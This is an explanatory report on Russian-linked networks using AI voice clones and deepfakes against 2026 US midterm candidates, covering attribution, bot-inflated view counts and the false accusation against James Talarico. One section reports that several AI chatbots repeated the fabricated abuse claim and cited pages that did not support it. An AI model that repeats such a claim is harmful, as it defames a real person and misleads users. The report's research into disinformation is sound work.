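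Jean Le Roux, a senior researcher at Graphika, said that the American material emerged just after the elections in Germany and Sweden, which he took as a sign that the network was moving on to its next target. That timing fits the mock news reports better than the first celebrity clips, which appeared before Swedes voted on 13 September. The operators seem to have started on the midterms while still working on Europe. Le Roux expected the campaign to intensify, saying "I don't think they're going to stop."

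### The fakes of Brandy Zadrozny

By 17 September, less than a week after MS NOW's report, the operators had also targeted the journalist who exposed the campaign. Shalev reports that fake clips were circulating in which Brandy Zadrozny of MS NOW seemed to retract her reporting.

Shalev concludes that operators who forge their debunkers "expect to get caught and have decided it doesn't matter". That may be right, and it would fit Matryoshka's habit of sending its own fakes to fact-checkers. A simpler explanation is that anyone who had heard that the celebrity videos were Russian could now come across a clip in which the reporter responsible for that story appeared to take it back. Even viewers who didn't fully believe the retraction might be left unsure about the original report.

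The evidence for these clips is weaker than for the celebrity videos because it comes only from Shalev's newsletter. The claim is still plausible, since the operators already had the tools to fake a real person's speech, and recordings of a television reporter's voice are as easy to get as an actor's.

### The campaign in October

Robert De Niro and Cher first appeared in public reporting on the videos in mid-October, when Bloomberg named them alongside Julia Roberts. Meduza's summary a week later attributes the warning about all three to Antibot4Navalny's first report, but The Insider's September articles name neither De Niro nor Cher. They may have been among the "others" in the original 16 videos, or the operators may have added them later. Either way, De Niro was a strange choice because he is one of Donald Trump's best-known critics in Hollywood.

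By the end of October, fake videos with the logos of the New York Times and ABC News also falsely reported that stars had taken money to support Democrats, according to *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026). Some carried the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and some featured Julia Roberts. These videos contradicted the September ones, in which the stars had turned against the party. The contradiction apparently didn't matter to the operators, since either version could put viewers off the Democrats.

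Gordon links this material to Storm-1516 and quotes Yuliia Dukach, an analyst at the private intelligence company Molfar, who said Storm-1516 had "entered the game" with deepfakes of celebrities and candidates. This is probably a mix-up with Matryoshka. The hashtag and the stolen logos were Matryoshka's, and Gordon's own article cites Bloomberg as attributing the fake election videos to that network.

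The confusion is understandable because Storm-1516 was also making mock news reports. In late October, a video styled as a newscast made false claims about Sherrod Brown, whom Matryoshka had attacked in September. It used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, and pictures of other former staff. Akbik said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Clemson's Darren Linvill judged that Storm-1516 probably made the video, partly because accounts that shared it had also shared the operation's earlier work.

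The supposed accuser in the Brown video was a real person, as in the Walz video of 2024, and the video was no more technically advanced. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, found that its makers had probably used AI to generate or manipulate it, but called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

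## How researchers traced the videos to Russia

On 12 September, while the celebrity clips were still appearing, The Insider reported that they came from Matryoshka, using evidence supplied by Antibot4Navalny. Graphika had reached the same conclusion by 18 September. Antibot4Navalny and Graphika both worked from social media posts and accounts, not secret intelligence.

Attributing the videos to Russia involves three claims that each need different evidence. Researchers can compare the videos with earlier posts by the Matryoshka network to show that they came from it. Showing that Matryoshka works for the Russian state requires evidence about who runs it and pays for it, which the videos can't provide. Showing that the Kremlin ordered a campaign against Democrats would require evidence from inside the Russian government.

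### The accounts that posted the videos

Researchers look for the accounts that first posted a video, because almost anyone may have shared it later. DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) describes videos about voter fraud that closely resembled Matryoshka's earlier work. Chinese bots helped spread them, so a researcher who started with those bots might have blamed China.

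Researchers next check what the first accounts to share a video had posted before. If those accounts had already spread Matryoshka's fakes, the people behind Matryoshka probably control them. This is the best evidence available from public data, because an outsider can copy a video's look more easily than post from someone else's account. It isn't proof, because dealers in hacked or abandoned accounts could sell several customers access to the same account.

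Antibot4Navalny relied on this kind of evidence for the midterm videos. The Insider said the links the group sent it confirmed that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka. But The Insider did not name the accounts or describe their earlier posts, so readers have to trust its judgement and the group's. A list of the accounts' older posts would have let others check the finding with less risk of promoting the new clips.

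Graphika described the accounts as likely "inauthentic or repurposed", meaning they were fake or had once belonged to someone else. X has since suspended those that posted the attacks on Democratic candidates. Graphika also linked to four related posts. One account name in the links refers to the Indian army and another apparently to an Uber driver. Someone inventing American voters would be unlikely to choose such names, so the operators probably hijacked or bought these accounts.

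### Timing and copied formats

The most detailed public description of Matryoshka's habits appeared a week before the celebrity clips. Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, analysed 269 of the network's posts about German state and local elections for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London. The posts dated from 24 June to 1 September and followed a strict routine:

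- The operators posted only from Monday to Friday, between 9 am and 9 pm German time, often in bursts with about eight minutes between posts.
- They published 61% of the posts between 3 pm and 7 pm, which is morning and midday on the US East Coast.
- Each post typically had one sentence introducing a false claim, tags for a long list of news or fact-checking organisations, and a video or picture imitating a media outlet.

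Matryoshka's earlier emails to newsrooms had also followed a working week, but the schedule alone can't show that the campaign came from Russia, because Moscow is only an hour ahead of Germany in summer.

The midterm posts do not fully fit this schedule. The Insider dated them to Friday 11 and Saturday 12 September, and Graphika dated the videos attacking Democrats to between Thursday 10 and Monday 14 September. Either the operators worked that weekend or The Insider's dates are slightly wrong.

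The format is a much closer match. On 1 September, ten days before the first clips that The Insider described, Matryoshka launched a fake campaign called #StopMerzToday, which urged Germans not to vote for Friedrich Merz's party. It included clips of Sarah Jessica Parker and the boxer Mike Tyson from their Cameo profiles. The videos opened with real footage of the celebrity, then cut to stock pictures while an AI imitation of their voice delivered the false message. In Parker's video, the fake voice promised used underwear to anyone who donated €100,000. Parker was then one of the first actors to appear in the midterm campaign, which again combined a hashtag, a celebrity and an appeal not to vote for one party.

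If the operators made the American clips in the same way, viewers would have heard most of the false speech over other pictures, which would explain why early descriptions don't mention lips out of sync with the words. This method might also explain the choice of lesser-known actors, many of whom sell messages on Cameo. Graphika, however, found real footage of Parker, Julia Roberts and others with added text claiming that they were promoting #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The operators may have used both methods.

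Matryoshka's operators also reuse clips. Maristany de las Casas found one under the hashtag #NoWeaponsforZelensky that showed the actor James Marsters with an imitation of his voice. The operators later used the clip again in a campaign to divide Germany. Michigan Public's *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024) describes an earlier fake, in which an imitation of Tom Cruise's voice narrates a phony Netflix documentary against the International Olympic Committee. Microsoft attributed the documentary to Storm-1679, its name for Matryoshka. That autumn, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2024) listed AI voiceovers and stolen media branding among the operation's main techniques.

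Stolen logos are weaker evidence than a recycled clip or an account's history, because anyone can copy CNN's logo and Storm-1516 has also made fake newscasts. Matryoshka does use them on a large scale, and impersonated more than 50 organisations in its campaign about Armenia alone, according to ISD.

### Shared themes

Matryoshka's material is consistently hostile to Ukraine, and the midterm clips attacked "the Zelensky regime". This is also weak evidence on its own, because many Americans oppose aid to Ukraine. The choice of targets doesn't point clearly to Russia either. According to *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉* (黃, 2026), Bloomberg later found attacks on Democrats in 29 of the 36 races for governor and 20 of the 35 for the Senate. Researchers said the campaign focused on Democrats because the party is more supportive of Ukraine. But governors don't vote on military aid, so the operators seem to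 have been attacking the party as a whole, as an American partisan might.

Graphika found that, after MS NOW exposed the campaign, videos emerged claiming that Democrats were running "false-flag operations" to blame Russia for interfering in the midterms. The videos imitated or falsely cited the BBC, CNN, Politico and VIGINUM, the French agency that had investigated Matryoshka. One fake Politico clip, dated 14 September, attributed a remark to MS NOW's Brandy Zadrozny about "hysteria" over Russian interference hurting the Democrats, which corroborates Shalev's report that the operators had faked her. In another clip, CNN seemed to report that Parker, Roberts and Christopher Lloyd were suing over the unauthorised use of their likenesses.

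Matryoshka had used similar material about Armenia. According to The Insider, its bots spread a fake quotation in which Bloomberg News's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, accused US senators of talking about "non-existent Russian disinformation". Another fake misused VIGINUM's name. An American prankster who attacked Democrats would have less reason to spend the following days defending Russia.

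Maristany de las Casas argues that these signs are most useful in combination and that none is proof by itself. An episode in October shows the risk of relying on one. After Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian-run accounts among supporters of Trump and Germany's AfD had fallen silent. Their main evidence was a chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network, but most of that traffic came from the company's search engine. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that AfD-related communities made 40,365 posts on 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier, a drop well within the normal range.

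### What Graphika and Clemson concluded

Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, published on 21 September, covers posts from 7 to 14 September about both countries. Graphika had "high confidence" that the material was produced by Matryoshka and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. It based this on "post and video characteristics and dissemination tactics", whereas Antibot4Navalny pointed to the accounts, so two different kinds of evidence support the link to Matryoshka.

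The foundation's role in the American campaign is unclear. Graphika's example of the foundation's work is a 7 September article accusing Merz of trying to "cleanse the electoral field" before Berlin's election. The American examples are all posts on X that fit Matryoshka's methods.

Graphika released another report on 23 October. According to NPR, it found that the Russian operations active in the midterms had also targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere that year. They used AI-generated audio and impersonated politicians, celebrities and news outlets. NPR gave no figures from the report and did not describe its method. The finding makes it less likely that the videos were a one-off American hoax, but it also covers Storm-1516 and does little to show who made any particular celebrity clip.

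Clemson's Media Forensics Hub contributed less to tracing Matryoshka than news coverage might suggest. The accounts that Clemson's Darren Linvill traced for NPR had spread Storm-1516's accusation against James Talarico. Meduza also credits Clemson, Graphika and the threat intelligence company Alethea with identifying Storm-1516's videos, and Antibot4Navalny with identifying the celebrity clips. Linvill told NPR about a wider Russian pattern, in which the operators had "run this playbook in half a dozen other countries" in six months. His comments support the view that Russia was targeting the midterms, but they do not separately confirm that Matryoshka made the celebrity clips.

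### Who the researchers are and what others can check

Antibot4Navalny's members are anonymous. They formed the group to expose disinformation about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, so they have good reason to hide their identities from the Russian authorities. They also have an obvious political commitment, and outsiders can't examine their qualifications or funding.

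The group keeps a detailed archive of Matryoshka's posts, which journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) used to identify more than 180 fakes about the German elections. DW's *Russian disinformation targets German elections* (2026) reports that the posts in the archive appeared only on weekdays. ISD's monitoring team found the same pattern in its own collection, which helps corroborate the group's German material but not its claims about the American accounts.

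Graphika is easier to hold to account because it is a named company that has published on influence operations for years. It also sells this kind of analysis, so attention to its findings helps its business. Its write-up includes dates, names of targets and some links, but not the number of accounts involved.

Outsiders can confirm that CNN never broadcast the clips, look for the original footage and compare the videos with ISD's published examples from Germany. They can't easily examine accounts that X has suspended. X has the best evidence of who controlled those accounts, such as login locations, phone numbers and payment details.

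### Matryoshka's link to the Russian state

Most of the evidence that Matryoshka is Russian, including its use of Russian-language Telegram channels and its links to state media, predates the midterms. One small clue came from the German campaign, when a Spanish-language post gave the liberal FDP's name as "SvDP", an abbreviation that makes sense only in Russian, where the word for "free" is *svobodnaya*. The text was probably translated into Spanish from a Russian version. This suggests that someone on the operation worked in Russian, but it doesn't show who employed them.

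In August 2026, DW wrote that no one had yet definitively linked Matryoshka to the Russian state. Julia Smirnova, a researcher at the Berlin monitoring centre CeMAS, told DW that it was a Russian campaign "with a very high degree of probability". She thought private companies specialising in digital marketing and political influence had probably carried it out for the state. German intelligence agencies had attributed Storm-1516 to Russia by then, but in September Maristany de las Casas was still urging them to begin the attribution process for Matryoshka.

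DW also cites a possible link to the GRU. The research group Gnida Project found technical connections between Storm-1516 and fake media campaigns similar to Matryoshka's. The link is uncertain because those campaigns may not be Matryoshka's own, and VIGINUM could not confirm direct GRU involvement in Storm-1516 in 2025.

Researchers choose their words to reflect this uncertainty. Graphika and Recorded Future call the operation "Russia-aligned", and ISD calls it "aligned with the Kremlin". These terms mean that the material serves Russian interests, but they don't specify who gives the orders. News outlets were often less careful. NV, summarising the New York Times, wrote that Graphika had attributed the midterm videos to a "Kremlin-linked operation". MS NOW's headline called it "Kremlin-backed", according to Greenfield.

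Researchers have gotten further in tracing Doppelgänger, which also targeted the midterms. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) attributes that operation with high confidence to two Russian contractors, the Social Design Agency and Structura. The web addresses of three of Doppelgänger's cloned news sites were registered on the same day in May 2025, and investigators can follow such records. Matryoshka's stand-alone clips leave less of a trail, which probably makes its operators harder to identify.

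### Copycats, contractors and deliberate imitation

The easiest alternative to reject is that a copycat made the videos. This is very unlikely, though the public can't see the strongest evidence against it. Greenfield was right that a teenager could make such a clip, and a copycat could have worked from ISD's description of the Parker video, published a week before the American ones appeared. But a copycat would also have needed a supply of hijacked or fake accounts and the time to attack candidates across the country. If Antibot4Navalny is right about the accounts' history, the copycat would also have needed access to Matryoshka's own accounts.

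Matryoshka's history is evidence against the theory that someone imitated it to frame Russia, perhaps to help the Democrats by making attacks on them look foreign. The fake "false-flag" reports encouraged viewers to believe this theory. But the network has operated since 2023 and has attacked Ukraine and its supporters in many countries. Anyone trying to frame Russia would have had to run that operation for three years or take over some of its accounts without the operators objecting. The Russian abbreviation could have been planted, but a Spanish post about a minor candidate in Saxony-Anhalt is an unlikely place to plant a clue.

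Public evidence does not rule out a contractor making its own decisions. The operators' office hours and repetitive work are consistent with a paid business, which would have to please its client. Maristany de las Casas warns that media coverage can help the operators show their funders that they are still relevant. A contractor might therefore have chosen famous Americans to attract headlines, without any official asking for them. Even if the Russian state pays for Matryoshka, it may have approved only a budget and a general aim.

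The claim that the Kremlin had authorised the midterm campaign came from classified US assessments, which the New York Times described on 18 September. Nothing that Antibot4Navalny, Graphika or Clemson made public shows that the Kremlin ordered it.

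## Mid-October: the inflated view counts

By mid-October researchers had a good idea of who had made the videos but were much less sure how many people had watched them. The obvious measure was the view count X displays on each post. According to Political Wire, Bloomberg reported on 16 October, 18 days before the vote, that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" to inflate the counts on fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates.

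According to Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's findings, the bots' posts showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views. A clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour, and then the count stopped changing. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg concluded that automated activity had inflated the counts.

This helps explain why videos with such high view counts had drawn so little attention. In September, Greenfield quoted a passage, apparently from MS NOW's first report, according to which the most popular celebrity posts had "just dozens of interactions". On 18 September, Corn (2026) wrote in *Putin Revives His War on American Elections* that the videos had not yet gone viral.

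Bloomberg's finding also casts doubt on some older view counts. During the 2024 campaign, a fake video showed a New York billboard with false claims about Kamala Harris's policies. The Record quoted a claim that the video got more than 100,000 views on X in four hours. Corn attributes the video to Matryoshka and repeats the figure. Real people may have watched it, but a fast-rising view count on a Matryoshka post is no longer good evidence that they did.

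### What X counts as a view

X's help page *About view counts* says that any logged-in user who views a post adds to its count, whether or not they follow the author. It mentions no minimum viewing time and no need to play an attached video. Authors' views of their own posts count, and one person can count more than once, for example by opening a post on a computer and then on a phone. The total may therefore be much higher than the number of people who viewed the post.

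Software that controls a logged-in account can open a post as a person would. If 30,000 such accounts each opened a clip seven times and X counted every visit, the clip would get 210,000 views from software alone.

Fake accounts are available in large numbers. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, regularly buys fake engagement to test how well social media companies stop it. In one test across seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate so far, but the centre still found manipulation cheap and easy to buy. Matryoshka's operators could have used their own bots or paid a commercial seller.

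The count can also leave people out. X does not include views of posts embedded in other websites, such as news articles, or views of copies on Bluesky or Telegram.

X can separate people from bots better than anyone else because it can see which accounts opened a post and how they behaved. Outsiders have less data, and City Desk (2025) reported that X and Meta had shut down tools for researchers in recent years. But anyone on X can still spot the pattern Bloomberg described by recording a post's view count every few minutes and comparing it with the likes and reposts.

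### Comparing views with likes and reposts

A clip that gains 200,000 views in an hour averages about 56 views a second. If it also drew 50 likes and reposts, in line with the "dozens of interactions" reported in September, it would have one reaction for every 4,000 views. This ratio is only an illustration, because it combines figures from two reports that may concern different posts.

Most people who see a post scroll past it, so a low rate of likes and reposts is weak evidence of inflated views on its own. But if one viewer in 200 had liked or reposted the clip, it would have had 1,000 interactions. Even at the rate of Storm-1516's campaigns in Armenia, one interaction for every 850 views, it would have had about 235.

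The content of the clips makes the lack of reaction stranger. The clips told viewers to share them, so those who believed them had a reason to, and many Democrats would have wanted to reply angrily.

It is also hard to see how 200,000 people could have found the post. A post from a little-known account usually needs a repost from someone with many followers, or a recommendation from the platform, to reach a large audience. Almost nobody reposted these clips, and platforms tend to recommend posts that people react to.

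The sudden stop is probably the best evidence of automation. Interest in a popular video normally fades over hours or days, as people open the app at different times. A count that rises quickly and then stops looks more like a completed order for a set number of views.

The views could have stopped suddenly for other reasons. X could have hidden the post after an hour, though this would not explain why so few people reacted before then. The operators could also have paid to promote the post until their budget ran out, since X counts views of promoted posts too. But real people see adverts, and some of them would have responded.

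Some people may still have watched. Several thousand real views could easily be hidden among 200,000 automated ones, and the public count does not separate them.

### Why the operators might inflate the counts

One possible aim is to manipulate X's ranking system into showing the clips to real people. In a parallel case on TikTok, an investigation published by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, examined 128 accounts before an election in Moldova. One bot-like account had posted 140 comments in a few weeks, including 37 on the videos of one account whose content was entirely AI-generated and 32 on those of another that also posted AI videos. The investigators saw this as an attempt to manipulate TikTok's algorithm.

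This explanation fits the midterm clips poorly. The Moldovan accounts faked comments, which make a video look as if people are discussing it. Matryoshka's clips had many views but almost no reactions, so they would have looked like posts that people ignored. If the operators were hoping for recommendations, the frozen view counts suggest they got few.

High view counts might also attract journalists, who often use them to decide whether a false claim matters. A clip with "100,000 views in four hours" makes a better story than one nobody has noticed. Matryoshka's operators have long sought press attention, and this time they got it without high counts. MS NOW covered the celebrity videos when the most popular posts had only dozens of interactions, because Antibot4Navalny had flagged the videos as part of a Russian operation.

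The operators may instead want to impress whoever pays them. The closest evidence comes from Doppelgänger, a separate operation that cloned news websites. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) uses hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Social Design Agency, the contractor involved in Doppelgänger. The agency kept a folder intended for the Presidential Administration, called "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It contained reposts of the false story about Zelensky's yachts and attempts to debunk it. The contractor was apparently presenting the debunkings to its client as proof that its work had been noticed.

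The folder also included reports about Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris in November 2023, and about a fake video threatening attacks on visitors to the Paris Olympics. Lyndell found that the team had failed more often than it had succeeded, which would give it a reason to collect anything that looked like a result.

Lyndell credits the yacht story to Doppelgänger, but Meduza's earlier article about Storm-1516 attributed it to that operation. The two operations may have cooperated, as other leaked documents from the agency suggest. Or the agency may have taken credit for someone else's success, and a contractor that exaggerates its results might also be tempted to buy views.

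This explanation fits the midterm figures best. A client in Moscow who receives a table of view counts may never check the likes, and a contractor who has to reach a target can stop buying views once the clip gets there. It would also explain why the operators did not fake more reposts. X shows which accounts reposted a clip but not which ones viewed it, so fake reposts would have helped researchers find more of the network's bots.

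But the folder is evidence about a different operation, and Lyndell describes press coverage and reposts in it, not inflated view counts. No public document shows who pays for Matryoshka or how they judge its work. The client may know that the views are fake and care more about volume. The Insider describes Matryoshka's aim as creating "noise", with fake profiles that each produce dozens of posts a day. Clemson's Darren Linvill made a similar point about Russian fakes in 2025, telling City Desk that their makers "throw a lot of spaghetti at the wall". Such an operation can accept hundreds of failures if one clip spreads widely.

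### Reporting on a fake that few people have seen

If bots produced most of the views, many Americans probably first heard of the celebrity videos from the news. Journalists could have given the campaign an audience it had not reached on its own.

The first reports show how hard this is to avoid. The Insider withheld links to the posts, but its headline included the phrase "pedophile Democrats". Corn noted that the clips had not gone viral, but quoted in full an obscene insult that the fake Sarah Jessica Parker directed at Democrats. Readers of both articles learned that the videos were fake, which is much better than seeing them on X without a warning, but they also learned of accusations that most of them would otherwise never have heard.

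Coverage can help the operators in other ways too. The Social Design Agency apparently expected its client to value debunkings. If Matryoshka's client also values them, the operators can report each article to it as a result. They can also turn the coverage into new material, as they did when they made clips in which MS NOW's Brandy Zadrozny seemed to retract her own story.

Not reporting on the clips would also have had drawbacks. Some people had seen them and would have found no correction. Candidates could not have answered accusations they did not know about, and other newsrooms might have mistaken the fakes for real CNN reports. The public also has a legitimate interest in knowing that a foreign state may be trying to influence an election, even when the attempt is going badly.

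Newsrooms often compromise by ignoring a fake until it has spread beyond the accounts that planted it. Inflated views undermine this rule because the operators have learned to fake the view count, which is the quickest measure of spread. If an editor waits for 100,000 views before covering a fake, a bot operator could choose when the story runs.

Looking at who is sharing a fake is safer than relying on its view count. City Desk describes a fake E! News video that its makers first spread through pro-Russian influencers with real followers. Elon Musk then reposted it. Once someone with a large following has shared a fake, ignoring it no longer keeps it from the public, and a correction can reach people who have already seen the claim. The accusation against James Talarico, which Storm-1516 began spreading four days after Bloomberg's report, drew a larger audience than the celebrity clips,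 so newsrooms had less reason to stay silent.

The problem is worse for officials because a government warning is itself news. In October 2024 the fake video about Tim Walz had already spread widely when federal officials blamed Russia for it, so their statement probably introduced the claim to few new people. A similar warning in September 2026 about clips with dozens of interactions could have multiplied their audience. Representative Jim Himes told reporters in October that the Russians were "throwing everything out there to generate a sense of chaos and anarchy", according to NPR. Officials add to that sense when they exaggerate the reach of a failed video.

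Exaggeration also makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Greenfield mocked the low numbers in MS NOW's report, joking that dozens of interactions were "Really gonna tilt some midterms". Greenfield was right that a handful of reactions is a poor reason for alarm.

Renée DiResta argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". DiResta gives the example of headlines that announce 200,000 Chinese fake accounts when the network behind them has spent months "yelling into the void". By that reasoning, the number of midterm clips and accounts measures how hard the operators were trying, and showing that the videos had an audience requires other evidence.

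Bloomberg's investigation shows one way to cover such a campaign while limiting the publicity it gets. It gave the clips some publicity by naming some of the stars and the hashtag, but it focused on the videos' faked popularity. That is useful to readers who later see a shocking clip with 200,000 views and hardly any likes. It may also be unwelcome to the operators if their client had believed the numbers.

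## 20 to 22 October: the false accusation against James Talarico

On 20 October, a month-old account on X posted two fake videos in which a supposed former pupil falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. Talarico was running against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, in a race that could decide control of the Senate. Within a day or so, several research groups linked the videos to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

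Early voting in Texas had begun on 19 October, and nobody who voted because of the videos could change their vote after learning that the videos were fake. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, told NPR that fakes released this late are meant less to shape voters' views than to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear.

### The real former pupil

The operators built the false accusation around some true details. Talarico taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and the man they impersonated was a pupil there. Anyone who looked up Talarico's career would have found that he did teach at the school.

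In a phone interview on 21 October, the former pupil said "it's not me" and called the video "very bad AI", according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He described Talarico as a great teacher who had never abused him. He thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook account to make the videos.

His denial is the best evidence against the accusation, because he was its only supposed witness. Lead Stories also ran the videos through a detection tool from the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, so these scores are less certain than they look. But there were also visible flaws in the videos. The lips didn't fully match the words, the blinking looked artificial, and the man's body and the background were unusually still. MPR News reports that Hany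 Farid, the Dartmouth deepfake researcher, also thought AI had probably generated the video.

Storm-1516's videos typically use face swapping, in which software tracks a real actor's expressions and head movements and redraws them, frame by frame, with a face built from someone else's photographs. The gestures look natural because a person made them. Linvill said the operators had paid an actor from West Africa for the Walz attack, according to a PolitiFact article reposted in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026).

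It is less clear that an actor took part this time. Linvill told PolitiFact that the new video was generated to look like a real man, and Lead Stories noticed a stiffness that would be odd in footage of a live performer. The operators may instead have animated a photograph, which is cheaper than hiring an actor.

### How the videos spread

The account that posted the videos used the former pupil's name and had few followers. Its profile gave a location in the United States, but X warned that the user might be hiding their real location, for example with a virtual private network. NewsGuard reported that X listed Romania as the country where the user had signed up. PolitiFact's summary says the account "is based in Romania", which goes too far, because the user could have faked that location as well.

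X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number. The number in Lead Stories' link works out at about 10:10 am on Tuesday in Texas. From there, NPR's account of the spread gives a rough timetable:

- **Tuesday morning:** 15 accounts that Linvill flagged as bots immediately shared the post.
- **Around 10 pm:** About 12 hours after the first post, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts of their own.
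- **Overnight and Wednesday:** Other accounts reshared those new posts in replies to politicians and journalists.
- **Late Wednesday:** By this time X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones. The owners of the other two had deleted their posts.

The second step was the most important because people who saw the video in a new post saw the name of a popular account they might already follow, rather than the name of a month-old account with few followers. The new posts could also stay online after X suspended the first account.

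Sellers (2026) reports in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* that one of the large accounts that spread the claim had more than 185,000 followers. Sellers also describes Elon Musk, who owns X, as the main financial backer of the Republican effort to defeat Talarico. X nevertheless removed the original posts for breaking its rules.

Lead Stories links to a copy of the original post archived just before noon on Wednesday, so the post was removed more than 25 hours after the videos went up. The fact-checkers were still saving evidence at about 2 pm, so they can't have published the former pupil's denial before then. MPR News reports that copies of the videos were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

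### Chatbots that repeated the claim

On Wednesday morning, before Lead Stories had published, NewsGuard asked several AI chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

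Its author, Jessica Brandt, is a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which the administration scaled back in 2025. Brandt blames a "data void", a period in which a new claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not. A chatbot that searches the web during that period may find little except the claim. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without deliberately targeting chatbots.

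A user who got a chatbot's answer about the accusation without being told that the accuser was fake would have come away believing something false, even though someone had in fact posted an accusation. Nobody has published figures on how many people asked, so the chatbots' share of the audience is unknown. Google and Microsoft, which had announced election safeguards in September, did not answer NewsGuard's questions.

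### Paid or sympathetic influencers

Linvill told NPR that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to spread false claims, much as a company pays them to promote its shoes. The influencers already belong to the audience the operators want to reach, and they know what it likes to hear.

The evidence that someone paid for the Talarico posts is circumstantial. One of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X. Researchers said all three had previously spread other stories attributed to Storm-1516, which could reflect a standing business arrangement or just partisans sharing anything damaging about Democrats without asking where it came from. The two deletions don't prove payment either, because an influencer might delete a post out of embarrassment or to avoid suspension.

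Russian operatives have often relied on people who did not know whom they were helping. Brandt writes that in 2020 they recruited freelance journalists, including Americans, to write articles aimed at left-leaning readers. An influencer paid by a marketing agency may know just as little about the client.

### Why researchers blamed Storm-1516

On 21 October, Graphika publicly attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence and judged them very likely to be deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). YAC News does not name its writers, but NPR also reports that Graphika thought AI had probably created the videos. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Gnida Project also attributed them to Storm-1516.

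As with the Sherrod Brown video, Linvill relied mainly on the sharing accounts' history of spreading Storm-1516's work. He also recognised the plot, telling reporters that "the story is recycled". In both 2024 and 2026 the target was a Democrat who had worked as a teacher, and the accuser was a former pupil whose identity the operators had stolen.

The plot's similarity to the Walz video is weak evidence on its own, because that video was famous and anyone could have copied it. The accounts that spread the new video are stronger evidence. Within about 12 hours of posting it, a copycat would have had to get it to several influencers with a record of spreading Storm-1516's stories. That is possible if those influencers sell posts to anyone, but it is much less likely than Storm-1516 having made the video.

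Meduza, summarising NBC News, lists Alethea, Graphika and Clemson among the groups that identified the operation. The news reports give more detail on Alethea's count of the views than on its reasons for blaming Storm-1516. None of this research identifies who ordered the videos, and the evidence tying Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence comes from earlier investigations.

### How large the audience was

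The published figures seem to conflict:

| Source of the figure | What it counted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Arrow News, cited by Sellers | Posts spreading the accusation, by Wednesday | More than 500,000 |
| Alethea, cited by NPR | One of the two videos, within 24 hours | About 857,000 |
| NBC News, cited by Meduza | One post, time of count not given | More than 1.3 million |

The figures most likely differ because they were counted at different times, while the total was still growing. If Alethea counted from the first post, its 24 hours ended on Wednesday morning. The original post was still online around noon, and the large accounts' posts may have stayed up longer, so one post could have passed 1.3 million views before it disappeared. Alternatively, NBC News may have counted a post that Alethea left out. Either way, the figures overlap, so adding them would count many views twice.

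The video had more than 850,000 views on its first day, which Brandt reports as the number of "people" who viewed it. The figures don't show how many viewers could vote in Texas.

Some of the views may have been automated. Readers can't compare them with likes, replies and reposts, as Bloomberg did for Matryoshka's clips, because the news reports don't give those numbers for the Talarico posts. But people were still sharing copies a week later, and the large accounts had their own followers. Both are better signs of a real audience than anything reported about Matryoshka's celebrity clips.

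The accusation against Talarico reached a modest audience by Storm-1516's standards. The Walz video drew about six times as many views in less than a day as Alethea counted for Talarico. Walz was running for vice president, so many more Americans had a reason to care about the accusation against him.

### One tailored story or many cheap clips

Matryoshka's operators released 16 celebrity videos in two days and went on to attack Democrats in most of the year's races for governor and the Senate, while Storm-1516's operators released two videos about Talarico. For these, they needed a candidate who had been a teacher, a real former pupil with photographs online, and an account in his name that they could set up a month ahead. It would be hard to do the same in dozens of races at once, because the research takes time and few candidates have a past that fits a story so well.

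The two networks also used bots differently. Bots seem to have made up most of the audience for Matryoshka's posts. The 15 bots on the Talarico post could have made a new account look a little less obscure, but the post's viewers came mainly through the large accounts.

Depending on influencers also made Storm-1516's operation more fragile. Fact-checkers could discredit the story with one phone call, and it reached its audience mainly through three accounts. X suspended one, and the people running the other two backed out. Matryoshka's clips attract hardly any viewers, but its operators lose very little when a fact-checker debunks a clip or X closes an account, because they have plenty of both.

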